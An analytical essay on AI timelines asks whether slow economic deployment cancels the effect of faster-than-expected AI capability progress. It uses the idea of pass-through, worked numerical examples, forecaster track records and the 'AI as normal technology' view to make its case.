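# Does slow deployment cancel the effect of faster AI progress on the arrival of transformative AI?

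## From a test score to an economic effect

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved faster over the past few years than most forecasters expected, while the economy has changed far less. A new ability has no economic effect until firms, hospitals and governments start using it, which usually takes years. Anyone estimating when AI will transform the world therefore has to decide how much sooner the economic effect will come if an AI able to do some kind of work arrives a year early.

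Slow deployment does not necessarily cancel the effect of faster AI progress. If deployment takes the same time whenever it starts, an earlier start still means an earlier finish. Similarly, a parcel that takes three days to arrive comes on Thursday if it is posted on Monday, and on Friday if it is posted on Tuesday. But if the delivery van leaves only on Wednesdays, parcels posted on Monday and Tuesday arrive together.

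### Two dates and the wait between them

Forecasters usually follow AI through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effect on the world, which must be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A brilliant system that nobody uses would not qualify, so we need to distinguish two dates. The capability date is when AI that can do a given set of tasks first exists. The impact date is when use of that AI has a given effect on the economy or the world. The deployment lag is the time between these dates, and most of it is taken up by diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular, productive use.

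In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record at predicting world events) compared the lag to a battery, in which capabilities charge up and then discharge more slowly. He was talking about driverless cars, which he expected to take over nearly the whole market eventually, but only after going city by city and "dealing with regulation after regulation".

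Pass-through is the share of a change in the capability date that carries over to the impact date. Suppose we expect AI to master bookkeeping in 2030 and transform accounting in 2036, but it masters bookkeeping a year early, in 2029. Pass-through is 1 if AI also transforms accounting a year early, in 2035, and 0 if it still does so in 2036.

Tom Davidson, who studied these questions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar distinction, but between speeds. His *Takeoff speeds report* separates how quickly AI capabilities improve as they approach and pass human intelligence from how quickly AI's impact grows from significant (he suggests adding about $5 trillion a year to world output) to transformative (for instance, a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth). Impact might grow more slowly than capabilities if regulation and safety worries keep advanced AI out of the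 economy and ease only over decades, or faster if delays to adoption shrink as the systems get better. Davidson thought the speed of impact was probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast, and his impact figures leave out various possible delays.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter companion piece, Davidson guessed that about three years would separate AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could do all of them, weighting each task by what people earn from doing it. He expected actual deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided the AI reliably did what its makers intended. His reasons were that new technologies normally take decades to show up in growth figures, that workers and organisations facing replacement would resist, and that people would hesitate to hand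 over decisions. He held this view weakly. Taken at face value, his estimates imply that the lag between capability and deployment would grow by about seven years over the process.

Davidson's measure of capability already includes part of the deployment lag. He counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations that prioritised them could finish within a year. An insurer might have claims that AI could assess in principle, but only after the company spent three years rebuilding its records. AI can already do this work by the looser standard of the capability date, but not yet by Davidson's. Two people could therefore agree on what happened and when but report different lags, because one measured from the first successful demonstration and the other from the point when conversion would take no more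 than a year. The lag after Davidson's starting point consists of the year or less of conversion, plus any delay caused by managers with other priorities, regulators and caution.

### How forecasters have done

The best-documented case of underprediction, meaning a forecast that puts a milestone too late or a score too low, comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 specialists and superforecasters. They stopped updating their AI forecasts at the end of October, a month before ChatGPT came out. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked what probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

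| Result later achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across the four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These are bad misses, but they count as fewer than four independent surprises because the same general progress in language models lies behind all four results. By contrast, the participants were too optimistic about two energy technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they overestimated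 the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by a factor of more than thirty. The climate questions concerned prices and working plants, while the AI questions concerned test scores. That difference may explain the opposite errors, but two energy technologies are too few to establish a general rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, policy researchers and superforecasters, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In late 2025 it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, making five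 years' expected progress in weeks. That score is less reliable than it looks because the section held only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out beneath the article. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

Forecasts of the "time horizon" also soon looked too low. This measure, devised by the evaluation group METR, rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it. In a LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best model to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Ajeya Cotra, a professional AI forecaster,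 predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by December, at the easier standard of 50% reliability. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

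The 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025 in a survey run by the website AI Digest did much better. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the answers, found the median forecast close to the result on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the forecast was 1.1 and the result 1.13. The forecasts were too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (88% against 80.9%), and too low on the computer-use test OSWorld (60% against 72.6%) and the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% against 82%). Calling them about right overall is fair, if slightly generous. But the forecasters greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure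 was $30.4 billion.

Most of these forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They were a self-selected group who were optimistic about AI capabilities, though many were pessimistic about the consequences. Their record matters here because a benchmark result gives people reason to change their forecasts only if it surprises them. If someone expected transformative AI in the early 2030s because they thought FrontierMath would reach 40% in 2025, that result gave them no reason to move the date earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* drew this inference, saying that because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, one would "naively" conclude that AI was on track for their median date of 2030.

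By the autumn of 2026, forecasts of AI progress were again proving mostly too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panellist. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but they passed $100 billion by July. Only the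 heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

Most forecasters were right, though, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd found none. If the lag between AI progress and its economic effect is, say, six years, the surprises of 2025 and 2026 would not appear in national accounts until the early 2030s, even if the whole head start were preserved. Today's flat figures are therefore equally consistent with a pass-through of 1 and a pass-through of 0. Revenue is some evidence that use is growing, since customers were paying for AI sooner than even the optimists predicted, although buying a subscription is a much smaller change than reorganising an industry.

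### What the argument assumes

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. The LEAP experts of 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, conditional on its arriving this century. Their survey defined it as commercially available AI that beats all but the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. These dates are largely about what AI can do, with a condition about price. If the same people have predicted intermediate milestones too late, the obvious correction is to move such dates earlier, and to move the date when AI transforms the economy earlier by the same amount.

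The panel has cautiously begun to make this kind of correction. In two surveys nine months apart, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of technologies, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the later survey, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or above, which is close to what transformative AI means.

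Applying the whole correction to the economy requires two premises. The first is that forecasters were surprised because capabilities really are growing faster than they assumed. Some of their error came from misreading curves. Todd admits that he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial, when on the usual pattern of progress it is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. This kind of error is consistent with the premise, because a forecaster who misread a steady trend still has to bring the date forward. The premise would be false if scores had risen without a matching rise in the ability to do useful work. There is some reason to doubt the premise on these grounds. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

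The better evidence for faster growth comes from inside an AI company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their own forecasts earlier in response. Davidson (2026) did the same, and wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Still, the estimate agrees with the public record of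 forecasts, and most of what follows assumes the first premise is true.

The other premise, the disputed one, is that the deployment lag stays roughly the same when the capability date moves. It rules out a lag that grows because the capability came early, as the Monday parcel's wait did. Lags can still be long and differ between tasks. Davidson's guess that deployment would take ten years where capability took three is compatible with the premise, as long as each task would have waited just as long if AI had mastered it a year later.

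## The view that a steady lag passes the whole gain on

The date an AI has its effect is the date it arrives plus the time it takes to spread. If it arrives a year early and still takes the usual eight years to spread, its effect also comes a year early. Slow deployment would cancel the gain only if the lag grew to nine years, so anyone who thinks it cancels the gain has to explain why the lag would grow.

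The best reason to expect a steady lag is that much deployment work can begin only when there is something to deploy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this work to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. A large company that wants Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has to get it past its lawyers and its security and compliance teams. Its leaders have to decide that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, explain it to people two levels below them, and plan how to roll it out to 3,000 developers. All this takes months. If the tool had come out a year sooner, the work would have started a year sooner, and it is hard to see why it would have taken longer.

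How long each firm takes to deploy AI can depend heavily on luck, as long as getting AI earlier doesn't make firms take longer on average.

Suppose that when a capability arrives one year early, the lag becomes k years longer. The impact then comes 1 − k years early, so pass-through is 1 − k. If early arrival adds nothing to the lag, k is 0 and the impact also comes a full year early. If it adds six months, k is 0.5 and the impact comes six months early. The gain disappears only when k reaches 1. Above 1, early arrival would delay the impact, as it might if a premature launch caused a disaster and then a long ban. k could also be negative if better AI shortened the lag, in which case the impact date would move by more than the capability date.

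Slow deployment does not imply that deployment will cancel the gain, because cancellation depends on k rather than on the size of the lag.

### A worked example

Suppose AI has to advance 10 units before it can do some important body of work. Forecasters expect it to advance 1 unit a year, so they expect the capability in 10 years. It instead advances 1.5 units a year, and the capability arrives in 6.7 years. Deployment then takes eight years, so the impact comes after 14.7 years rather than the 18 the forecasters would have predicted. The capability and the impact both arrive 3.3 years earlier than forecast.

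The gain carries over in full when measured in years, but not as a percentage. The wait for the capability has shrunk by 33%, but the wait for the impact has shrunk by only 18.5%, because faster progress did not shorten the eight years of deployment. With a lag of twenty years, the total wait would shrink by 11%. So AI progressing 50% faster than expected does not mean that the economy will be transformed in two-thirds of the expected time.

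To cancel the gain, the lag would have to grow from 8 years to 11.3, an increase of more than 40%. A sceptic has to show that AI arriving ahead of schedule would add those 3.3 years of delay.

These dates are uncertain, so we assume that the impact date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of six years. This gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the impact comes within six years of the central date. The spread would be about this large if the standard deviation were 4.5 years for the capability date and four years for the lag, and the two errors were unrelated. The table gives the chance that the impact comes within ten years, using the same spread throughout.

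| Case | Capability arrives after | Lag | Impact comes after | Chance of impact within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast pace | 10 years | 8 years | 18 years | 9% |
| True pace, pass-through 1 | 6.7 years | 8 years | 14.7 years | 22% |
| True pace, pass-through ½ | 6.7 years | 9.7 years | 16.3 years | 15% |
| True pace, pass-through 0 | 6.7 years | 11.3 years | 18 years | 9% |

With full pass-through, the chance of an impact within the decade more than doubles. Part of that increase depends on using a normal distribution, whose thin tails make early dates start out very unlikely. Real forecasts are usually wider and more lopsided. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting transformative AI soon. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that it arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in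 the one after, and 24% at some later date.

A lopsided curve for our example might keep the midpoint at 18 years but have an 80% range of about 6 to 50 years. Moving that whole curve 3.3 years earlier raises the chance of impact within ten years from 23% to 35%. This gain of 12 percentage points is about the same as before, but the chance grows by half instead of more than doubling, so the gain in percentage points is the safer figure to rely on.

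### Forecasters who add a lag

Amodei adds a lag to his forecast of when the capability will arrive. He told Patel he had a hunch that we would have a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work people do. He was less sure how long trillions of dollars in revenue would take to follow. He said it might take one or two years, or at a stretch five, though he doubted it would take that long. In the slow case he described, the capability comes in 2028 and the revenue takes two more years, arriving by 2030.

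Amodei also applied this reasoning to Anthropic's own spending. The company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion, so at that rate it would be $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two in advance, and Amodei refused to order enough for that much revenue. If the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, he said, a company that had ordered that much would go bankrupt. This fear makes sense only if a delay in the capability also delays revenue, which it would hardly do if deployment took until 2030 regardless.

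Amodei sells the technology whose spread he is predicting, and his threshold is lower than the one for transformative AI. Patel put the world's wages at around $50 trillion a year, so AI companies could take in a few trillion while most work went on as before.

The years a forecaster adds to a timeline can reflect more than slow deployment. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, wrote that transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years, barring substantial delays or disasters such as a major war. He counted AI as transformative if, among other possible signs, world output rose 30% above its previous peak within a year. After he allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that his model was wrong, his median was about 20 years. We can't treat the difference as a five-year deployment lag, because some of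 it reflects doubt about the model.

In the comments on the article, Barnett explained part of his estimate. With his preferred inputs, Davidson's takeoff model gave a median date of about 2032 for growth above 30%. He added about four years because robots were still unimpressive and much of the world's work is physical. A reader replied that if software was improving as quickly as Barnett assumed, another of the model's settings should also change, which would bring its dates forward by about three years.

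Suppose Barnett had agreed and moved the model's date three years earlier, to 2029. If he meant that robots would be ready four years after the software, his answer should also move three years earlier, from 2036 to 2033. If he meant that robots would be ready in 2036 regardless of progress on the software, his answer should stay at 2036. Both readings are consistent with "add four years", and their forecasts differ only when the capability date changes.

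In the same discussion, the reader also objected that the effect of regulation is very uncertain. The reader thought there was at least a 20% chance of no significant regulation, coordinated delay or outside shock if AI advanced wildly over the following seven years. This is a good reason to use a range of lags instead of one average, since the chance of an early impact comes mostly from the cases where the lag is short. But it doesn't count against adding the lag to AI's arrival date, because if every lag in the range stays the same when AI comes early, the whole range of impact dates moves earlier by the full amount.

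### Why a preserved gain may still arrive late

Even with a pass-through of 1, the impact may be many years away. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists when it will change the economy. One expert could therefore predict artificial general intelligence by 2030 and another no major effect on labour until 2045, and both could be right.

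If we treat that gap as a constant lag of 15 years, getting the capability in 2028 would bring the effect on labour forward by two years, to 2043. That gain would hardly alter a government's plans for the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues don't claim that the gap is fixed. They note that American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, but they warn against assuming that AI will take as long, because software can spread through the cloud almost at once.

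The length of the lag also determines how much earlier capability matters within a given period. In the worked example, with the same normal curve and full pass-through, faster progress would raise the chance of impact within ten years from 37% to 59% if the lag were two years, but only from less than 0.1% to 0.3% if it were twenty. Impact comes 3.3 years sooner in both cases, but someone planning only for the next decade could reasonably ignore the gain in the second.

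Economists seem to expect some of the gain from faster AI progress to reach the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study, asked academic economists, among other groups, what would happen to the US economy if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed humans at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the study, the median economist predicted annual growth of 3.5% in that case, against 2.5% with no assumption about AI. The economy would be worth $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, so it would reach $43.7 trillion six or seven years sooner.

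We can't calculate a pass-through from this, because the survey gives no figure for how many years early the rapid scenario would be. The economists gave that scenario an average probability of only 14%. But they would have had no reason to raise their growth forecasts if they had thought deployment would completely cancel faster progress. They also did not expect anything transformative. Growth of 3.5% is very good for a rich country, but far from the tenfold acceleration that Davidson uses as an example of transformative impact.

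The study also separated two kinds of disagreement among its forecasters. The blogger Bayesian Investor quotes its finding that, for GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about how far AI would have progressed accounted for 0.3% of the variance in the forecasts, while disagreement about what would follow from a given level of progress accounted for 16.1%. He suspects that he disagrees with the median participant mostly about the speed of diffusion, and he expects the effects on the whole economy to become obvious in about early 2030.

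With a lag of five years or more, a breakthrough in 2027 would barely show in 2030 growth even if pass-through were 1, so these figures don't show that AI progress matters little and deployment matters a lot. People can also disagree enormously about the length of the lag while agreeing about k. Someone who expects deployment to take five years and someone who expects thirty could both agree that a capability arriving a year early would have its impact a year early.

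### Harder work or earlier arrival?

Much of the evidence for slow deployment compares one kind of work with another. Amodei pointed out to Patel that Covid vaccines reached the public in about a year and a half, while polio still survives in remote places decades after a vaccine was invented. Davidson's estimates imply a longer wait for the last tasks than for the first. These comparisons show that some jobs have longer lags than others, but not that the same job would have had a longer lag if the technology had come sooner.

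Adding an easier task to the worked example shows the difference. AI has to advance only 4 units to do it, and deployment takes two years.

| Task and pace of AI progress | Capability arrives after | Lag | Impact comes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, forecast pace | 4 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Easier task, true pace | 2.7 years | 2 years | 4.7 years |
| Harder task, forecast pace | 10 years | 8 years | 18 years |
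| Harder task, true pace, lag unchanged | 6.7 years | 8 years | 14.7 years |
| Harder task, true pace, lag longer because AI came early | 6.7 years | 11.3 years | 18 years |

The deployment lag grows from two years to eight as AI moves on to harder work, and it grows by the same six years at either pace of progress. Someone living through the faster world would see deployment fall further behind, but the faster pace would not be the cause. As long as each task keeps its own lag, faster progress brings deployment forward by the full gain, which is 1.3 years for the easier task and 3.3 years for the harder one. The gain is lost only in the last row, where the harder task takes longer to deploy than it would have if AI had mastered it at the slower pace.

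We can observe only one history for each task, so we never see how long hospitals would have taken to adopt a system if it had arrived three years later. The next best approach is to ask what causes a delay and when it starts. A two-year clinical trial starts when there is a drug to test, so an earlier drug means an earlier result. But a power line due to open in 2035 will open then whether the AI that needs the electricity is ready in 2028 or 2033.

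Anton Leicht's objection in *Homeostatic AI Progress* does bear on k. He argues that the faster AI advances, the more friction it meets. He contrasts the sudden automation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with the slower automation of farming, which left time for people to move to the cities and find other work. Very fast AI progress would similarly give institutions less time to adapt and make a political crackdown more likely. The delay he describes therefore depends on the speed of progress, which is what a sceptic about pass-through needs, and he explicitly says that he is not asking people to lengthen their timelines by a fixed amount. But he doesn't estimate how strongly the delay depends on speed, and a k of 0.1 would fit his account as well as a k of 1.

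Some of the friction Leicht describes would slow AI development itself. The supply of chips for the next couple of years is already largely settled, so if a new model is very useful, companies will have to spend more of their computing power on serving customers and less on building its successor. Suppose this cut the true pace in the worked example from 1.5 units a year to 1.25. The capability would arrive after 8 years and the impact after 16. The economy would gain two years instead of 3.3, but pass-through would still be 1, because the loss occurred before deployment of the new capability began. Benchmark scores should eventually reflect this kind of friction, but they would not reflect a backlash that kept a finished system out of hospitals.

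Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a similar limit on capabilities, taken from the view that AI is a "normal technology". On this view, developers in many fields can improve their systems only by learning from real use, as the makers of driverless cars had to learn from road trials. The capability date would then depend partly on earlier deployment, so we couldn't bring it forward without changing anything else.

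Another way to model adoption is to give it a separate curve. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one curve for the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects and another for how often people use AI on those tasks. Both curves depend on the calendar date, and the model multiplies them. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks at the start of 2030 and people use it for 40% of the instances of those tasks, so AI performs 12% of the economy's work, counted by task.

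Now suppose the range of tasks AI can do grows a year ahead of that schedule, while the adoption curve stays where it is. With the scenario's values, AI would reach the 12% mark only about four months early, so roughly a third of the gain would pass through. AI could do more tasks by then, but people would be at an earlier point in learning to use it. This fraction depends on how the curves multiply and on values that Korinek and colleagues chose for illustration, so it is not an estimate of the real pass-through. It does show that most of a head start can be lost even in a model where progress and adoption are both steady. If the adoption curve also moved forward by a year, AI would reach the 12% mark a full year early.

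## The view that adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think the pace of adoption is largely independent of the pace of AI progress. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and institutions change slowly however good the technology is. On this view, developing AI a year sooner would mostly lengthen the wait for adoption by a year.

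### From a method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan gave an example of each in a World Bank talk with the same title as their essay.

| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make AI more capable | Large language models | Research and, in some fields, learning from real use |
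| Products | Companies build tools around the methods | An AI code editor | Turning a capable model into a useful tool |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the tools | People making simple apps with AI | Users' learning curves |
| Adaptation | Organisations, professions and laws change | Extreme personalisation | Changes that many people have to agree on |

An AI method can be available in a product long before many people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. The method already existed, but wider use depended on a better product. This supports the division into stages, but it also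 shows that some barriers to adoption can disappear very quickly.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. Inventing better equipment a year sooner would hardly have helped, because better equipment was already available.

Software development has a milder version of the problem. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) divided it into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a result that someone can answer for. AI speeds up the coding, which he put at about a third of the work. If AI wrote all the code instantly and nothing else changed, the same team would get only 50% more work done. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about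 AI tools, is less sure that the other parts will stay the same, because AI also helps him decide what to build and check the result. He agrees, though, that a deep understanding of the code and the business is still what makes him valuable.

Slow stages alone don't cancel a head start. It disappears only if the later stages are waiting for something other than better AI.

Narayanan thinks adoption sets the pace. In Seoul, he listed the barriers: unreliable systems, the work of connecting AI to existing software, professional know-how that models can't access, and regulations that prohibit useful applications. He expects people to clear these gradually, perhaps over a couple of decades, even if the models stop improving. In his view, no laboratory milestone would release the benefits at once, because the economic potential already exists and is "not gated by capability".

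Reliability fits this list badly because it is a property of the AI, which its makers could improve. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain why firms hesitate. A system that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks can take those tasks over, but one that might fail on any task 30% of the time needs constant supervision. If AI developers solved this problem a year early, one of the barriers to adoption would fall a year early.

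Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and they told the new converts that they might have misunderstood it. They had never predicted that capabilities would stall, so they didn't count a weak model, or a breakthrough the next day, as evidence for or against their view. This is a reasonable defence of their account of how technology spreads. But a breakthrough can be consistent with that account and still change when transformative AI arrives, if some industry was waiting for the capability.

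Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence that AI's impact is hard to predict from its capabilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting AI's progress up to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he got the social effects mostly wrong, which he conceded. This shows that a forecaster can be right about the technology and wrong about what people do with it, but one forecaster's record can't show whether faster progress brings the social effects forward.

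Some observations would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. If a field changed soon after agents reached that level, adoption would not have been the main obstacle there. A commenter on the forum thread *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would be evidence against the view because it needed little integration, regardless of its benchmark scores.

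### A model with a readiness date

The readiness date is when laws, organisations and infrastructure can absorb a capability, whenever someone invented it. Even then, firms need some minimum time to install the technology and fit it into their work. A simple model of the view has the impact come at the later of two dates:

impact date = the later of (capability date + integration time) and (readiness date)

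Suppose that in the worked example readiness is 18 years away and integration takes 2 years. At the forecast pace, AI arrives after 10 years and firms could have it working after 12. At the true pace, it arrives after 6.7 years and could be working after 8.7. Either way, firms have to wait until year 18 to deploy it. The sceptic can therefore use the readiness date to explain why the deployment lag would grow from 8 years to 11.3.

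| When readiness comes | Impact at forecast pace | Impact at true pace | Years gained | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 18 | Year 18 | Year 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 10 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 8.7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 8 years after the capability arrives | Year 18 | Year 14.7 | 3.3 | 1 |

Pass-through is positive when the economy is ready before the capability arrives. If laws and organisations are ready in year 8, they are ready before AI is, and the whole gain carries over. If they are ready in year 10, faster progress can bring transformative AI forward only to year 10, and the rest of the gain is lost. Pass-through would also be positive for very difficult work that AI might not master until long after everyone was ready for it.

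Pass-through is also positive when the arrival of the capability starts the preparation. In the last row, legislators and managers do nothing until the AI exists and then take eight years to prepare. At the forecast pace, the impact comes in year 18, as it does in the first row, so we could not tell the two cases apart from that history alone. They differ only in what would have happened if AI had come sooner.

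Faster AI progress may matter more before organisations start adapting than after. If they started when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, releasing it a year earlier might have made them ready most of a year sooner. A better model in 2027 would not necessarily do the same, because they would already be adapting. Narayanan's argument that the barriers will come down without further improvements in the models is about this later progress. Someone could accept it and still think that the first surprising advances brought transformation closer.

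The readiness date is uncertain, so faster AI could still bring some gain. Suppose the date follows a normal distribution centred on year 18, with a standard deviation of six years. There is then an 84% chance that readiness comes after year 12 and the economy gains nothing from faster AI, and a 6% chance that readiness comes before year 8.7 and the economy gains the full 3.3 years. In the remaining cases the gain is partial. The average gain is about 4 months out of a possible 40, a pass-through of 0.1, so even someone who fully accepts this model should bring their forecast forward slightly.

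Someone who is unsure about the model itself should bring the expected arrival of transformative AI forward by more. A forecaster who gives even odds to a pass-through of 0 and a pass-through of 1 should expect it to arrive earlier by half of the 3.3 years, even though neither theory predicts that result. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their worldview with its rivals risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge", and that if they are wrong they are probably wrong wholesale, but their warning is about building theories, not averaging forecasts.

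Faster AI progress could make the change larger and more sudden even if it doesn't alter the date. In the worked example, AI would have advanced 27 units by year 18 at the true pace, against 18 at the forecast pace, so organisations would have much better AI to adopt once they were ready. This is awkward for anyone who expects the impact to be gradual. The best answer is probably that firms and professions won't all be ready at once, so they would adopt the better AI at different times.

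Slow adoption by institutions does not delay people who can misuse AI without institutional cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. If AI becomes able to break into hospital networks a year earlier, criminals could use it to do so a year earlier. The case for low pass-through is about productive work, and harmful uses could arrive much sooner.

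### What economists expect

Economists seem to hold a moderate version of the view. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger and his colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. They invited economists who study AI or technological change, along with prominent economists including Nobel Prize winners, and weighted the answers to correct for non-response.

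The economists expected AI to improve. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI runs semi-autonomous laboratories and completes coding tasks that take a person five days. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Yet their median growth forecast, with no scenario assumed, was 2.5%, only half a percentage point above the 2.0% that governments and private forecasters typically predict over the medium run, according to the paper's abstract.

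They were very unsure of their 3.5% growth forecast for the rapid scenario. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1.0%, which would be a poor year today, to 7.0%, which would double the economy in about ten years.

Not all of their reasons imply a pass-through of 0. Several economists wrote that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. That could set a readiness date, provided nobody builds faster because AI has arrived. Others cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, but even with a long lag, AI that arrives earlier can have its effect earlier by the same amount. A third group expected an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars to hold growth down. Those would lower growth however fast AI improved, but they don't affect whether earlier AI would have an earlier effect. Some economists doubted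 that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

The survey comes close to measuring pass-through, but Karger's team asked how much growth there would be if AI were far more capable in 2030, not how much sooner a given amount of growth would come. An extra percentage point of growth in the economists' answers could mean that the benefits start earlier, which would be a positive pass-through, or that they start when they would have anyway but are larger because the AI is better, which would be a pass-through of 0.

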